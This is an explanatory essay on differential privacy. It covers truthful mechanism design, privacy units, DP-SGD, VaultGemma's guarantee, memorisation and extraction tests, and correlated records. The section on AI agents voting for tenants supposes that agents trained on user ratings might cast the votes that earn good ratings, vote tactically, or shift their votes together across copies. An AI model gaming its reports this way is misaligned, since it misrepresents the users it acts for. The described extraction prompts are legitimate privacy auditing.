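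Roth's solution makes each buyer's own purchase depend on their report. The seller still uses differential privacy to pick the price, but sells only to people who claimed a value at least that high. A buyer who says 50p can't buy when the price is £1, so lying costs them 18p on average if the others are honest. This works well in the example because the higher price is likely. A lie that matters only at a price the seller almost never picks would still cost almost nothing.

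Nissim and colleagues fix this with a lottery. With probability 1 − r, the organiser runs the exponential mechanism. With probability r, the organiser ignores the reports, picks an outcome at random, and makes each participant act on it as their report implies they would want to. Suppose that every lie costs the liar at least γ under some outcome, and that the random choice picks each such outcome with probability at least p. Lying then costs at least r·p·γ on average in the random part of the lottery. It gains at most 2ε in the other part, by the simple limit they use, so honesty is the best strategy if

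r · p · γ ≥ 2ε.

They illustrate this with a government that can afford two of three retraining programmes and lets each person attend whichever of the two they ranked higher. People have a reason to rank their second choice last, to improve their first choice's chance of being funded. Under the lottery, anyone who does this risks being sent to the programme they like least. If the three programmes have utilities of 1, ½ and 0, a person who swaps second and third place loses ½ when the lottery picks those two programmes, which it does with probability ⅓. The probability of a random choice, r, must therefore be at least 12ε. At ε = 0.01 the government has to choose at random 12 per cent of the time. At ε = 0.1 the condition is impossible to meet, but the tighter limit based on total variation shows that 23 per cent is enough.

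With more participants, ε and r can both shrink, and the expected loss compared with the best outcome falls roughly in proportion to √(ln n / n) for n participants. But the penalty alone can't ensure honest reports. Nissim and colleagues describe a seller who usually charges the revenue-maximising price and relies only on the threat of the penalty to keep buyers honest. If all the buyers claim a very low value, one who tells the truth raises their own price from almost nothing to nearly the full value of the product. That loss outweighs the penalty for lying, so everyone keeps lying.

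The lottery also works only if the organiser can hold people to their reports by restricting what they do after the result. Voters in a three-way election do nothing afterwards that could be restricted. Nissim and colleagues mention letting a randomly chosen participant dictate the outcome instead, but among 100 voters, a lie then harms the voter who told it only if that voter is chosen, which happens one time in 100. Their condition would require an ε of at most 0.005, and at that level a 60 to 40 majority wins only 51 per cent of the time.

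Other methods can also make honesty strictly better. Leung and Lui (2012), in *Bayesian Mechanism Design with Efficiency, Privacy, and Approximate Truthfulness*, suggest checking a small number of participants, which works for facts such as age or income. They also credit Huang and Kannan's *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* (2012) with payments that make the exponential mechanism exactly truthful while keeping it private. Leung and Lui warn that the lottery might not preserve privacy, because holding people to their reports can reveal what they reported.

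Leung and Lui also think that approximate truthfulness is often enough, because telling the truth is easy, working out a profitable lie takes effort, and many people feel bad about lying. Their reasoning is plausible for a person who stands to gain a fifth of a penny, but it relies on an assumption about people that is independent of ε.

### Reporters who value privacy itself

Some participants also care about what the outcome reveals about them. *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (Chen, Chong and colleagues, 2012) builds on Xiao's finding that these participants may lie even if a mechanism is both differentially private and exactly truthful. In an exactly truthful mechanism, lying never improves a participant's outcome, but it may not worsen it either, and with any ε above zero the outcome can still reveal something about them.

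Chen and colleagues add a privacy term to each person's utility. They assume that an outcome has little effect on a person's privacy if its probability would have been almost the same whatever that person reported. The effect is at most F(x), where x is the largest ratio between the outcome's probabilities under any two reports the person could have made, and F(x) approaches zero as x approaches 1. Differential privacy limits this ratio to e^ε, so the effect is at most F(e^ε).

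They apply this to an election in which the organiser adds random noise to the margin between two candidates and announces only the winner. With the noise and all other votes held fixed, if one person's vote doesn't change the winner, lying changes neither the outcome nor what the outcome reveals. If it does, an honest vote elects the candidate that person prefers, while the privacy term differs between the two results by at most 2F(e^ε). Honesty is therefore best for anyone who values their candidate's victory at 2F(e^ε) or more. For a voter who values that victory at £100 and has a privacy cost of up to £200 × ε, honesty is best at any ε up to 0.25.

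This threshold doesn't depend on the number of voters, which answers part of the earlier objection. In a landslide, an honest vote is very unlikely to change the winner, but the expected privacy harm from voting honestly shrinks just as fast, because it occurs only when the vote would change the winner.

In *Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design*, Nissim and colleagues make a weaker assumption about privacy: a person's total harm from lost privacy is at most v·ε, where v measures how much that person cares about privacy. Nissim and Xiao point out in *Mechanism Design and Differential Privacy* that this assumption also covers sudden harms, such as losing a job offer when an employer's suspicion passes some threshold. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their model handles such cases poorly.

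With the weaker assumption, the harm from lost privacy may not shrink with a person's influence, so people need a separate reward for honesty. Nissim and colleagues use the example of a publisher that asks readers to name their favourite magazine and sends each a free copy of the one they name. Encryption hides who received what, and the exponential mechanism picks which magazine the publisher announces as most popular. A reader who lies gets a magazine worth at least g less to them and avoids at most v·ε in privacy harm, so honesty is best if ε < g/v. If the right magazine is worth £2 more and v is £20, ε has to be below 0.1.

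No ε is small enough for everyone, because some people may value privacy very highly. Nissim and colleagues therefore set a ceiling on v and ignore the answers of people who report a v above it. These people keep the ε guarantee but may have a reason to lie. The guarantee also covers each person's reported v, since people with something to hide may care more about privacy.

Someone's privacy loss is hard to measure if the observer doesn't know whether they are honest. In another of the paper's examples, Alice is making Bob a sandwich and asks whether he wants rye or wholewheat bread. Bob is equally likely to prefer either and would rather she didn't know which. He could answer truthfully or toss a coin, and either way Alice would hear one word with a 50 per cent chance of being "rye". Under Xiao's original measure, which is based on how much information the answer carries about the preference,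 Bob loses as much privacy as possible if he answers honestly and none if he tosses a coin. Nissim and colleagues use v·ε instead because it doesn't depend on Bob's strategy.

### AI agents that report for a user

Suppose the 100 voters are tenants choosing between two plans for renovating their building, and each sends an AI agent to vote. The limit on the gain from lying still holds, because the proof does not depend on who submits the report or how they choose it. The limit applies to the tenant's utility and to any objective the agent has learned, provided that objective is bounded and depends only on which plan wins.

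That last condition needs checking, because an agent's report can have consequences outside the vote. A tenant might read the agent's vote and rate the agent, and the developer might train it on those ratings. The agent would then have a reason to cast whichever vote earns a good rating, and noise in the election wouldn't weaken that incentive. In the magazine poll, Nissim and colleagues assume that encryption hides everything except the public result. An agent may also leave logs, send messages to other agents and store notes for its next task, so the organiser would have to find out who can read them.

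Small gains may also matter more to an agent than to a person. In the three-way vote, the tactical voter gained 0.4 per cent of the stake, too little for most people to notice. Detecting a difference that small from results alone would take about 80,000 elections with each kind of vote. No person will see that many, but a developer could easily simulate them, and training that rewards good results could then teach the agent to vote tactically. Leung and Lui's point that a profitable lie is hard to work out is weak here, because the developer has to do the work only once for all copies of the agent. If all 100 tenants use copies of one model, they may also change their votes together.

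Penalties are easier to enforce on software. An agent that says a download is worth £1.20 to its user can be set up to buy automatically at any price up to £1.20, as Roth's version of the auction requires. But a false report harms the user, so the penalty deters the agent only if its training made it care about the user's results.

The mechanism may itself be a trained system. Reusche and Della Penna tested a learned auction with five bidders and three items. The most that one bidder could gain by lying was 0.337 without noise in training, 0.151 at a noise setting of 0.05, and 0.198 at 0.09, so more noise did not reliably reduce the gain from lying. The lowest revenue fell from 1.99 to 1.71 and then 1.19 across the same settings. These are preliminary results from a few small experiments, but they are a reason to measure the incentive to lie in a learned mechanism as well as calculate a bound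 on it.

It is also uncertain whether an agent will act on the promise. Even if its instructions state that ε is 0.1, an agent that learned to vote tactically in ordinary elections may keep doing so. When agents act for users, the organiser can test this as Leung and Lui suggest, by asking a few tenants which plan they prefer and comparing their answers with the votes. This test can't be used on a chatbot's answer to the casino question, because there is no user whose preference could be compared with it.

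## What counts as one record

In the tenants' election, one vote is one record. Text for training a language model has no equally natural unit. A developer can count a sentence, a document, a block of fixed length or everything one person wrote as one record, and the same ε protects something different in each case.

### Neighbours and privacy units

Neighbouring datasets differ in one record, and Ponomareva and colleagues list three ways to define that difference. Under the add-or-remove definition, one dataset has a record that the other lacks. Under the replace-one definition, both have the same number of records, but one record has different contents. Under the zero-out definition, one dataset has a blank dummy where the other has a real record.

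Replacing a record amounts to removing the old one and adding the new one, so a mechanism with a small δ and ε = 1 under add-or-remove has an ε of up to about 2 under replace-one. For example, in a sum of numbers between −1 and 1, removing or blanking one number changes the sum by at most 1, while replacing −1 with 1 changes it by 2, so hiding the replacement takes twice as much noise.

The size of the record, or privacy unit, usually matters more. Under example-level privacy, a record is one training example, such as an email or a row in a table. Language models usually train on sequences, or blocks of consecutive tokens, and the guarantee is sequence-level if each block is a record. Under user-level privacy, a record is everything one person contributed. Developers can also choose a smaller unit, such as one user's data from one month, or a larger one, such as all the patients of one hospital.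 Larger units protect more but leave fewer records to learn from. Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning a language model privately takes at least tens of thousands of units, and few datasets cover that many hospitals.

*User-Level Differential Privacy With Few Examples Per User* (2023) points out that many private learning algorithms assume each user contributes a single record. Real users often contribute several, so it matters what happens to the guarantee when several records change together.

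### Group privacy

Suppose that D₀ and Dₖ differ in k records. Changing those records one at a time gives a chain of datasets D₀, D₁, …, Dₖ in which each is a neighbour of the next. Applying the definition to the first two links gives

Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] + δ ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ(1 + e^ε).

Each further link multiplies everything so far by e^ε and adds another δ. After k links,

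Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(Dₖ) ∈ S] + δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

The sum in brackets is a geometric series, equal to (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). The guarantee for a group of k records therefore replaces ε with kε and δ with δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

The growth in δ is easy to overlook. If ε is 1 and δ is one in a billion for a single record, then for a group of ten records ε is 10 and δ is about one in 78,000.

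A developer can use this rule to turn an example-level guarantee into a user-level one. *Training Differentially Private Ad Prediction Models with Semi-Sensitive Features* (2024) describes a procedure that keeps at most k examples from each user, then runs the example-level mechanism on what remains. This requires much more noise, because a user-level ε of 1 with ten examples per user requires an example-level ε of 0.1. *Learning with User-Level Privacy* (2021) notes that the extra noise significantly harms the model, and develops methods that protect a user's whole contribution directly.

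### How private training works

The standard method for training a model privately is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. In ordinary training, the software takes a random batch of examples and computes a gradient, a list with one number for each weight, which gives the direction in which to adjust the weights to improve the model's predictions. It then moves the weights a small step and starts again with a new batch. DP-SGD modifies this loop:

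1. Form a batch by including each example independently with some small probability.
2. Compute a separate gradient for every example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient, which means shrinking it to length C if it is longer than C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise to every coordinate of the sum, and divide by the expected batch size B.
5. Use this noisy average to update the weights.

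In symbols, with gᵢ for the gradient of example i, the noisy average is

(1/B) · ( Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise ),

where the noise in each coordinate has a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σC.

Clipping is necessary because, for any fixed amount of noise, an unusual example could have a gradient too large to hide. After clipping, blanking one example changes the sum by at most C, whatever the example contains. The noise multiplier σ sets the size of the noise relative to C.

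The remaining task, called accounting, is to add up the privacy loss over all the steps. Basic composition is far too pessimistic here. For 100,000 steps with ε = 0.001 each, it gives a total of 100. The advanced composition theorem, which Ponomareva and colleagues quote from Dwork and Roth, gives a total for T steps of

√(2T · ln(1/δ′)) · ε + Tε(e^ε − 1),

at the price of adding δ′ to the total δ. With δ′ at one in ten billion, the same 100,000 steps come to about 2.2. The total is so much lower because the privacy losses of individual steps vary at random and rarely all reach their maximum. The random choice of batches reduces the loss further, since an observer doesn't know which steps used a given example. Modern accounting software tracks the whole distribution of the loss and usually gives a still lower total.

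Every update uses only the noisy average, so the finished model has the same guarantee by the post-processing property. The guarantee also covers any text the model generates, no matter how often people query it.

### VaultGemma's guarantee

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, which was then the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), training took 100,000 steps of about 518,000 sequences each, with a noise multiplier of 0.614.

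The batches had to be that large for the gradients to stand out from the noise. Across a billion weights, noise at this level has a total length of about 19,000 × C. Half a million clipped gradients can add up to as much as 518,000 × C, while a batch of 5,000 could reach at most 5,000 × C, well below the noise.

The guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, under the zero-out version of neighbouring. The training data contain 13 trillion tokens, roughly 12.7 billion sequences, so δ is slightly larger than one divided by the number of records, while Dwork and colleagues want it to be much smaller. A δ this large would be alarming for a mechanism that published random records. It matters less for DP-SGD, because the same training run also satisfies differential privacy with a somewhat larger ε and a much smaller δ.

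The choice of record is a bigger weakness. Google's software packed short documents into one sequence and split long ones across several. It also sampled documents from better sources more often, up to seven times for a single document, though fewer than three times for most sources. The report states that repeated sequences count as separate records.

Consider a document that fits into one sequence and appears seven times. Group privacy gives ε = 7 × 2 = 14. The ratio of output probabilities with and without the document can then be as high as e^14, or about 1.2 million, compared with 7.4 for a single copy. The additive allowance becomes

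1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ × (e^14 − 1)/(e^2 − 1) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵.

If an observer gave the document a one in a million chance of being in the data, a single copy could raise that to about seven in a million. Seven copies could raise it to 55 per cent, even before counting δ. A document of 5,000 tokens fills about five sequences, so seven copies would occupy about 35 records, and the formula gives no protection for that many.

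These figures are upper limits, and the true loss may be smaller. Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Data Too*, cite tighter results for groups of records under DP-SGD. Even so, "ε ≤ 2" is not a bound for whole documents, let alone for people. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in Google's *VaultGemma* announcement, explain that the model "essentially does not know" a fact found in only one sequence, but can generally supply a fact found in many. They also recommend user-level privacy wherever the data can be matched to users.

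### Two tests of the same model

Google tested whether VaultGemma had memorised its training data. The team took about a million samples spread uniformly across the sources of that data, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. It never did, even when the team allowed differences of up to 10 per cent. All the earlier Gemma models, which Google had trained without differential privacy, reproduced some of their training data in this test.

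In a 2026 workshop paper, *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi ran almost the same test on text that a model is much more likely to memorise. They chose 100-token passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text. The first half of each passage had only one continuation in the Pile, and the second half was not trivially repetitive. The results for the 14,460 passages that remained after filtering were as follows.

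| Model | Exact continuation | Within 10% of the original | Exact in at least one of five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | not given |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | not given |

Private training seems to have reduced memorisation of these passages by only about 30 per cent. The comparison with Gemma 2 2B slightly overstates the reduction, because Gemma 2 2B has twice as many weights as VaultGemma and larger models memorise more. Llama 3.2 1B is the same size as VaultGemma and scored almost the same as Gemma 2 2B, but Meta trained it on different data.

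This does not breach the guarantee, which limits the effect of one sequence. Diwan and colleagues chose text that was likely to appear in many sequences, and they agree that Google's result is consistent with the per-record guarantee. Group privacy also gives a rough idea of how many copies are needed for a leak. In one of their examples, VaultGemma received the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking string of 40 characters, and correctly produced the second half. A model trained without the hash would have practically no chance of guessing it. Multiplying that chance by e^(kε) still gives a number close to zero, so the limit on the probability of a correct answer is essentially the enlarged δ. This limit is about 0.002 per cent for seven copies, 0.8 per cent for ten and 46 per cent for twelve. For thirteen or more copies, the formula no longer limits the probability.

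If Google's guarantee is correct, that hash was probably in ten or more training sequences. This is plausible, because two source documents sampled seven times each would supply fourteen copies. But Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they could not count the copies or confirm that a passage was there.

The same problem affects their second experiment, in which they gave the model 200 prompts such as "Email address of [name] is". Two of the answers contained details that matched real people on the web. That is worrying in practice, but it provides little evidence about the guarantee, since nobody outside Google can tell how often those details occurred in the training data.

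In the May 2026 blog post *Two numbers from VaultGemma*, Dreben argues that both teams can be right because they measured different things, and that developers should commit to specific tests before they see the results. Dreben also lists technical details that outsiders need in order to check the accounting but that are missing from Google's public documents, including the clipping length C and the probability of sampling each sequence.

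Protection in practice can be much stronger than the theorem guarantees. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) hid email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data, repeating each between 1 and 50 times. They then prompted the model with the text preceding each item and checked whether the reply contained it. With ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B reproduced at least half of the items that had occurred ten times. Clipping without noise raised that threshold to 50 repetitions for Llama and 20 for Gemma. With full DP-SGD at ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, none of the four models tested reproduced any item, even after 50 repetitions.

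At those settings, group privacy guarantees nothing for four or more copies. The finding that the models leaked nothing at 50 copies is therefore experimental, and it applies to these attacks and this fairly gentle fine-tuning (three passes over the data at a low learning rate). A stronger attack could find a leak without contradicting any theorem.

### Secrets that spread across records

Counting copies requires a definition of a copy, and Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that nobody can give one for ordinary language. In their main example, Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob asks about custody of the children and later tells Charlie the news. Deleting Alice's messages leaves two of Bob's that reveal the same secret, one of which never mentions divorce. Removing duplicates wouldn't help, because no two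 messages are alike.

Brown and colleagues argue that secrets often have no single owner. They found an employee of the energy company Enron who had emailed his wife's social security number to a colleague, although she had never contributed to the dataset herself. But the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on whom a record is about. If the number occurs only in the husband's emails, user-level privacy for him protects it as well as it protects his own number. Ownership still matters for consent, since nobody asked the wife.

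Brown and colleagues also claim that secrets have no clear borders, which does limit what the guarantee means. Differential privacy hides what a record adds to the data, so it can't hide what the other records would reveal anyway. They would prefer "secret-level" privacy, in which a record is everything that reveals a given secret. But a developer would have to find all those passages first, and differential privacy is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to identify what is sensitive.

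User-level privacy partly addresses this problem. The usual version assigns each email only to its sender. Ganesh and colleagues improve on this by assigning it to the sender and all the recipients. They define two datasets as neighbours if they differ in the text of any or all of the emails that involve one person. Alice's record then includes her whole conversation with Bob, including his question about custody. The definition keeps fixed who wrote to whom, so it protects what people wrote but not the fact that they were in contact.

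To train under this definition, a developer has to limit how many examples involve each person. Finding the largest set of examples within that limit is computationally intractable in general, so Ganesh and colleagues go through the examples, starting with those that involve the fewest people, and keep each one unless someone in it has already reached the limit. In a test on abstracts of scientific papers, with authors as users and a limit of two papers per author, this method kept about a fifth of the abstracts. It also favoured papers with few authors, which were less useful for training. Compared with a random selection of the same size, this bias reduced accuracy about as much as dividing ε by 1.4 or more.

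Even this definition does not cover Bob's message to Charlie, since Alice is neither its sender nor its recipient. Brown and colleagues had already pointed out in 2022 that protecting whole conversations would not cover a secret repeated in other conversations. Ponomareva and colleagues reply that group privacy still applies. If five members of a family discuss one member's illness, and each has user-level privacy with ε = 1, the illness is protected with ε = 5.

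That is better than nothing, but at ε = 5 an observer's confidence can rise from 1 per cent to 60 per cent. For larger groups the reply fails. Brown and colleagues mention the more than 300 journalists who worked in secret on the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore companies, for over a year. With ε = 0.1 for each journalist, the group's ε would be 30, which allows a factor of about ten trillion. The secret was no less sensitive because 300 people knew it. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people wrote for the general public. Their objection leaves the theorem intact, and they accept that real leakage is often far below the bound, but they are right that a user-level ε can't be read as a promise to keep a user's secrets. (People's records can also give one another away without repeating a secret, simply because the people are alike.)

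### What private training costs

VaultGemma is much less capable than Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy. The technical report also compares VaultGemma with the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
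| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google describes this performance as comparable to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma used Gemma 2's older training recipe. Still, the largest relative loss is in recalling facts, as one would expect, because DP-SGD limits each sequence's influence regardless of its content. It therefore suppresses an obscure public fact just as it does a private phone number.

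When a language model hasn't learned a fact, it often invents something instead of leaving the fact out. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They had models write encyclopedia articles on given topics, used another language model to split each article into claims, and checked the claims against Wikipedia. For articles about AI, 43.2 per cent of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 51.9 per cent for Gemma 3 1B. For science articles, the figures were 39.5 and 50.4 per cent. GPT-2 scored 39.1 per cent on the science topics, even though the Wikipedia articles on those topics were all created after its release.

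The effect was smaller when they used private training only for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an older model with six billion weights, on Wikipedia articles it had not seen. On the AI articles, 37.7 per cent of its claims were correct without privacy, 33.8 per cent at ε = 16 and 31.6 per cent at ε = 8. The figure for the original model, without fine-tuning, was 32.9 per cent, so the model trained at ε = 8 had apparently learned nothing useful about these topics. Human annotators who checked a sample also found more unsupported claims with privacy than without. An ε of 16 allows a single sequence to change the probability of an output by a factor of almost nine million, so a developer can lose some accuracy and still get very little formal protection.

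Ramesh and colleagues trace the problem to private training spreading the model's probabilities over more possible next tokens, including wrong ones. This effect was stronger at smaller values of ε. They also trained a small version of GPT-2 on invented facts about the capitals of fictional places to measure how often a model has to see a fact to learn it. Without noise, the model learned facts that occurred once in each of 15 passes over the data. At ε = 30, a fact had to occur 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts, even at that frequency.

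Those thresholds would be lower with more data and larger batches. VaultGemma has an ε of only 2 and still answers about one trivia question in nine correctly, because each of its training steps averages the noise over half a million sequences. Few organisations that want to fine-tune a model on their own confidential records have close to that many.

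## Whether the other records can be held fixed

The definition of differential privacy compares databases that differ in one record, with all the others held fixed. In practice, records rarely vary so independently. Relatives share genes, classmates catch the same flu, and copies of one language model tend to give the same answers. One record can also affect another, as when an AI agent acts on what one user told it and this changes what other users say later. The guarantee still holds when records are merely correlated, but correlation limits what anyone can conclude from it. If earlier records influence later ones, the guarantee itself can fail, depending on how that influence occurs.

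### Correlated records and the no-free-lunch theorem

*Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Population Processes* (Yang-Zhao and Ng, 2024) describes an outbreak of flu in a close community, so contagious that almost certainly either everyone has it or nobody does. Suppose a health office tests 1,000 people there, including Alice, and publishes the number infected, using the Laplace mechanism with ε = 0.1. The noise typically changes the count by about 10, so a reader can easily tell 0 from 1,000 and therefore knows whether Alice has the flu. A reader who guesses "infected" whenever the published count is above 500 will be wrong about once in 10²² attempts.

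By the earlier formula, a reader who starts out 50 per cent sure ends up at most 52.5 per cent sure at this ε, but the formula assumes that the reader already knows every other record. In this outbreak, such a reader would know Alice's status before seeing the count.

Kifer and Machanavajjhala showed in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011) that every useful mechanism has this problem. Suppose a mechanism is accurate enough that its output distinguishes k particular datasets. Each dataset has its own set of outputs, the sets don't overlap, and the output falls in the right set with probability at least 1 − γ. Suppose also that an observer believes the data must be one of these k datasets, each equally likely, and wants to guess a secret that has a different value in each. The observer's chance of guessing correctly is 1 in k before seeing the output and at least 1 − γ afterwards. In the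 flu example, k is 2 and γ is about 10⁻²². A mechanism that protects every secret under every possible distribution of the data therefore can't produce outputs that distinguish any datasets, which makes it useless.

Kifer and Machanavajjhala concluded that records must be independent for deleting someone's record to hide the evidence that they took part. Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal went further in *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, writing that differential privacy "implicitly assumes" independent records. They used friendships on Gowalla, a location-sharing social network, to infer users' locations from differentially private answers computed from its data. Their remedy, dependent differential privacy, adds more noise when pairs of records depend more strongly on each other. The data's owner has to estimate that dependence. Overestimating it only adds unnecessary noise,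 but underestimating it can break the guarantee.

The attack works, but part of the measured leak does not come from the mechanism. In the comments below the post, Changchang Liu confirms that an attacker who knows the friendships has some information about the users even at ε = 0, when the output contains no information about them.

### The causal reading

The definition of differential privacy does not assume that records are independent, because it contains no distribution over datasets. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2019), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, trace the dispute to two meanings of "Alice's record changes". It can mean that an observer learns her record is different, which is also evidence about other people's records, or that somebody alters her entry in the database, which is not evidence about theirs.

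Write O for the output, Dᵢ for one person's record and r for a possible set of values for all the other records. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, write do(Dᵢ = d) for setting the record to d by intervention. Then

Pr[O = o | Dᵢ = d] = Σ Pr[others = r | Dᵢ = d] · Pr[M(r, d) = o],

Pr[O = o | do(Dᵢ = d)] = Σ Pr[others = r] · Pr[M(r, d) = o],

where both sums run over all values of r. Now replace d with d′. In the lower equation, the weights Pr[others = r] stay the same and differential privacy limits the change in each of the other factors to e^ε, so the whole sum changes by at most e^ε. In the upper equation the weights change as well, and nothing limits by how much. Learning that Alice has the flu moves almost all the weight from datasets with no infections to datasets with 1,000. Setting her entry to "infected" raises the count by one.

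Tschantz and colleagues prove that a mechanism satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0 exactly when the causal version of the bound holds for every record and every distribution of the data. The version based on observation follows only if the records are independent or the observer knows all the other records. The no-free-lunch theorem concerns what an observer can infer, so it doesn't contradict the guarantee. The dispute arose because a small causal effect does not imply a small correlation.

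The condition has to hold for every distribution, including unrealistic ones. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* (Desfontaines, 2020) studies weaker definitions that cover only data of an expected kind, and gives a counterexample by Adam Smith in which every record occurs three times. A mechanism looks for an altered copy, corrects it to match the other two, and then publishes the whole database. Altering one record has no effect on the output, so a causal definition restricted to such data counts this mechanism as perfectly private. The mechanism does not satisfy ordinary differential privacy, which must also hold for data without triplicates.

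Tschantz and colleagues use a family to explain the difference between a person's record and the facts behind it. Ada and her son Byron both join a survey about a genetic disease, and the survey publishes its result with ε-differential privacy. Ada's health status affects the result through her own answer and through Byron's, since he may inherit the gene. A different status could change both records, so the ratio of output probabilities can be as high as e^(2ε). At ε = 1, this is about 7.4, compared with 2.7 if only Ada's record changed. The exponent doubles only in the worst case. If Byron has the disease half the time when Ada has it, and never otherwise, the ratio is at most (e + e²)/2, or about 5.1.

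Byron's genes have no effect on his mother's, so his status can affect the result in only one way, and the limit for him is e^ε. The same limit applies to Ada's answer, as opposed to her status. But an observer can still infer something about Byron from what they learn about Ada, so the result may reveal more about him than this limit suggests.

The family's combined loss is at most 2ε if we measure the effect of changing both statuses at once, but 3ε if we add Ada's 2ε to Byron's ε. Tschantz and colleagues prefer the larger figure for two people, since each loses privacy, and the smaller one for two facts about one person, such as weight and waist size.

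The limit on the gain from lying still holds when records are correlated, because Ada can change her answer without changing Byron's. The bound on expected values holds for the same reason. But the limit on a reader's confidence fails unless that reader knows the other records.

Suppose all thousand AI systems in the survey are copies of one model and answer the casino question alike. The published count then reveals every answer, as it did with the flu. At ε = 0.1, changing one submitted answer still changes the output probabilities by at most a factor of e^0.1. Changing the weights that the copies share could change all thousand answers, which raises the limit to a factor of e^100.

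### Secrets about you and secrets from you

Frank McSherry, who co-wrote the 2006 definition, replied to Liu and colleagues in the comments. He wrote that differential privacy conceals the data that comes *from* each individual but not the data *about* them. Only Ada can supply her survey answer, but Byron's answer can also reveal her genes, which are a fact about her. McSherry added that even when records are correlated, differential privacy still guarantees that nothing bad will happen to Ada as a result of taking part.

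Mittal answered that correlated data are the normal case. Removing his own genetic data from a database may not protect him if a close relative's data are in it, and engineers who apply differential privacy without noticing this may give users less privacy than they expect. McSherry agreed with the example but questioned whether anyone has a right to suppress a relative's data to protect their own. In his view, a person's genome isn't really that person's secret. Elsewhere he called the stronger goal "forgettability" and challenged its supporters to explain why it counts as privacy. As of 2019, Tschantz and colleagues knew of no explicit response to that challenge.

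A public fact can create the same confusion as a relative. *Differential Privacy and Publicly Known Constraints* considers noisy counts of employees at different salary levels, where known relationships between the counts let each one serve as another estimate of the same number. It shows that an attacker who knows everyone else's salary level can average these estimates to remove most of the noise and work out Alice's level. If the total ε is small, the output can't have moved this attacker from doubt to certainty. The public facts and the other salaries must already have revealed Alice's level, even though the output appears to have done so.

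McSherry's position describes the theorem correctly, and it is most persuasive when people decide for themselves whether to take part. In *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (Song, Wang and Chaudhuri, 2016), a school or workplace makes that decision for the whole group. Alice can't withhold her flu status, so knowing that withholding it would have made no difference is little comfort to her. The AI systems in the casino survey are in a similar position if their developers submit the answers.

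Even a person who can refuse to take part may gain little by it. Tschantz and colleagues discuss a neural network that predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs. If its makers had trained it with differential privacy, anyone could still apply it to a photograph of someone who had refused. To prevent this, that person would have to persuade many others to refuse as well.

### Pufferfish privacy

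Kifer and Machanavajjhala's own alternative, Pufferfish privacy, makes the designer state what needs hiding and what the data might look like. The designer chooses a set of secrets, a set Q of pairs of secrets that an observer must not be able to tell apart, and a set Θ of probability distributions that might have produced the data. In the flu example, one pair consists of "Alice has the flu" and "Alice does not have the flu", and Θ contains models of how flu spreads. (A pair can also describe two otherwise identical tasks for an AI agent that differ in one private fact, such as its client's upper limit in a price negotiation.)

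A mechanism M is ε-Pufferfish private if, for every distribution θ in Θ, every pair (s, s′) in Q whose members both have a positive probability under θ, and every output w,

e^−ε ≤ Pr[M(X) = w | s, θ] / Pr[M(X) = w | s′, θ] ≤ e^ε.

Here X is the random dataset drawn from θ, so the probabilities reflect both uncertainty about the data and the mechanism's randomness. By Bayes' rule, the output can multiply or divide the odds between s and s′ by at most e^ε for an observer whose beliefs match some θ in Θ. Ordinary differential privacy with δ = 0 is the special case in which each person's value is a secret and Θ contains every distribution that makes people's records independent.

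Stating the correlations can greatly reduce the noise needed. Song and colleagues consider publishing the total time a person spent on each activity over a long period without revealing what the person was doing at a particular moment, such as 10:30 on 4 January. A week of readings taken every minute has 10,080 entries. At ε = 1, hiding a single entry requires noise of about 1 minute, which is too little to hide a half-hour walk. Group privacy for all the entries requires noise of about 10,000 minutes, as much as the entire week. If knowing what the person is doing now does little to predict what they will be doing an hour later, Pufferfish privacy requires noise of roughly 60 minutes.

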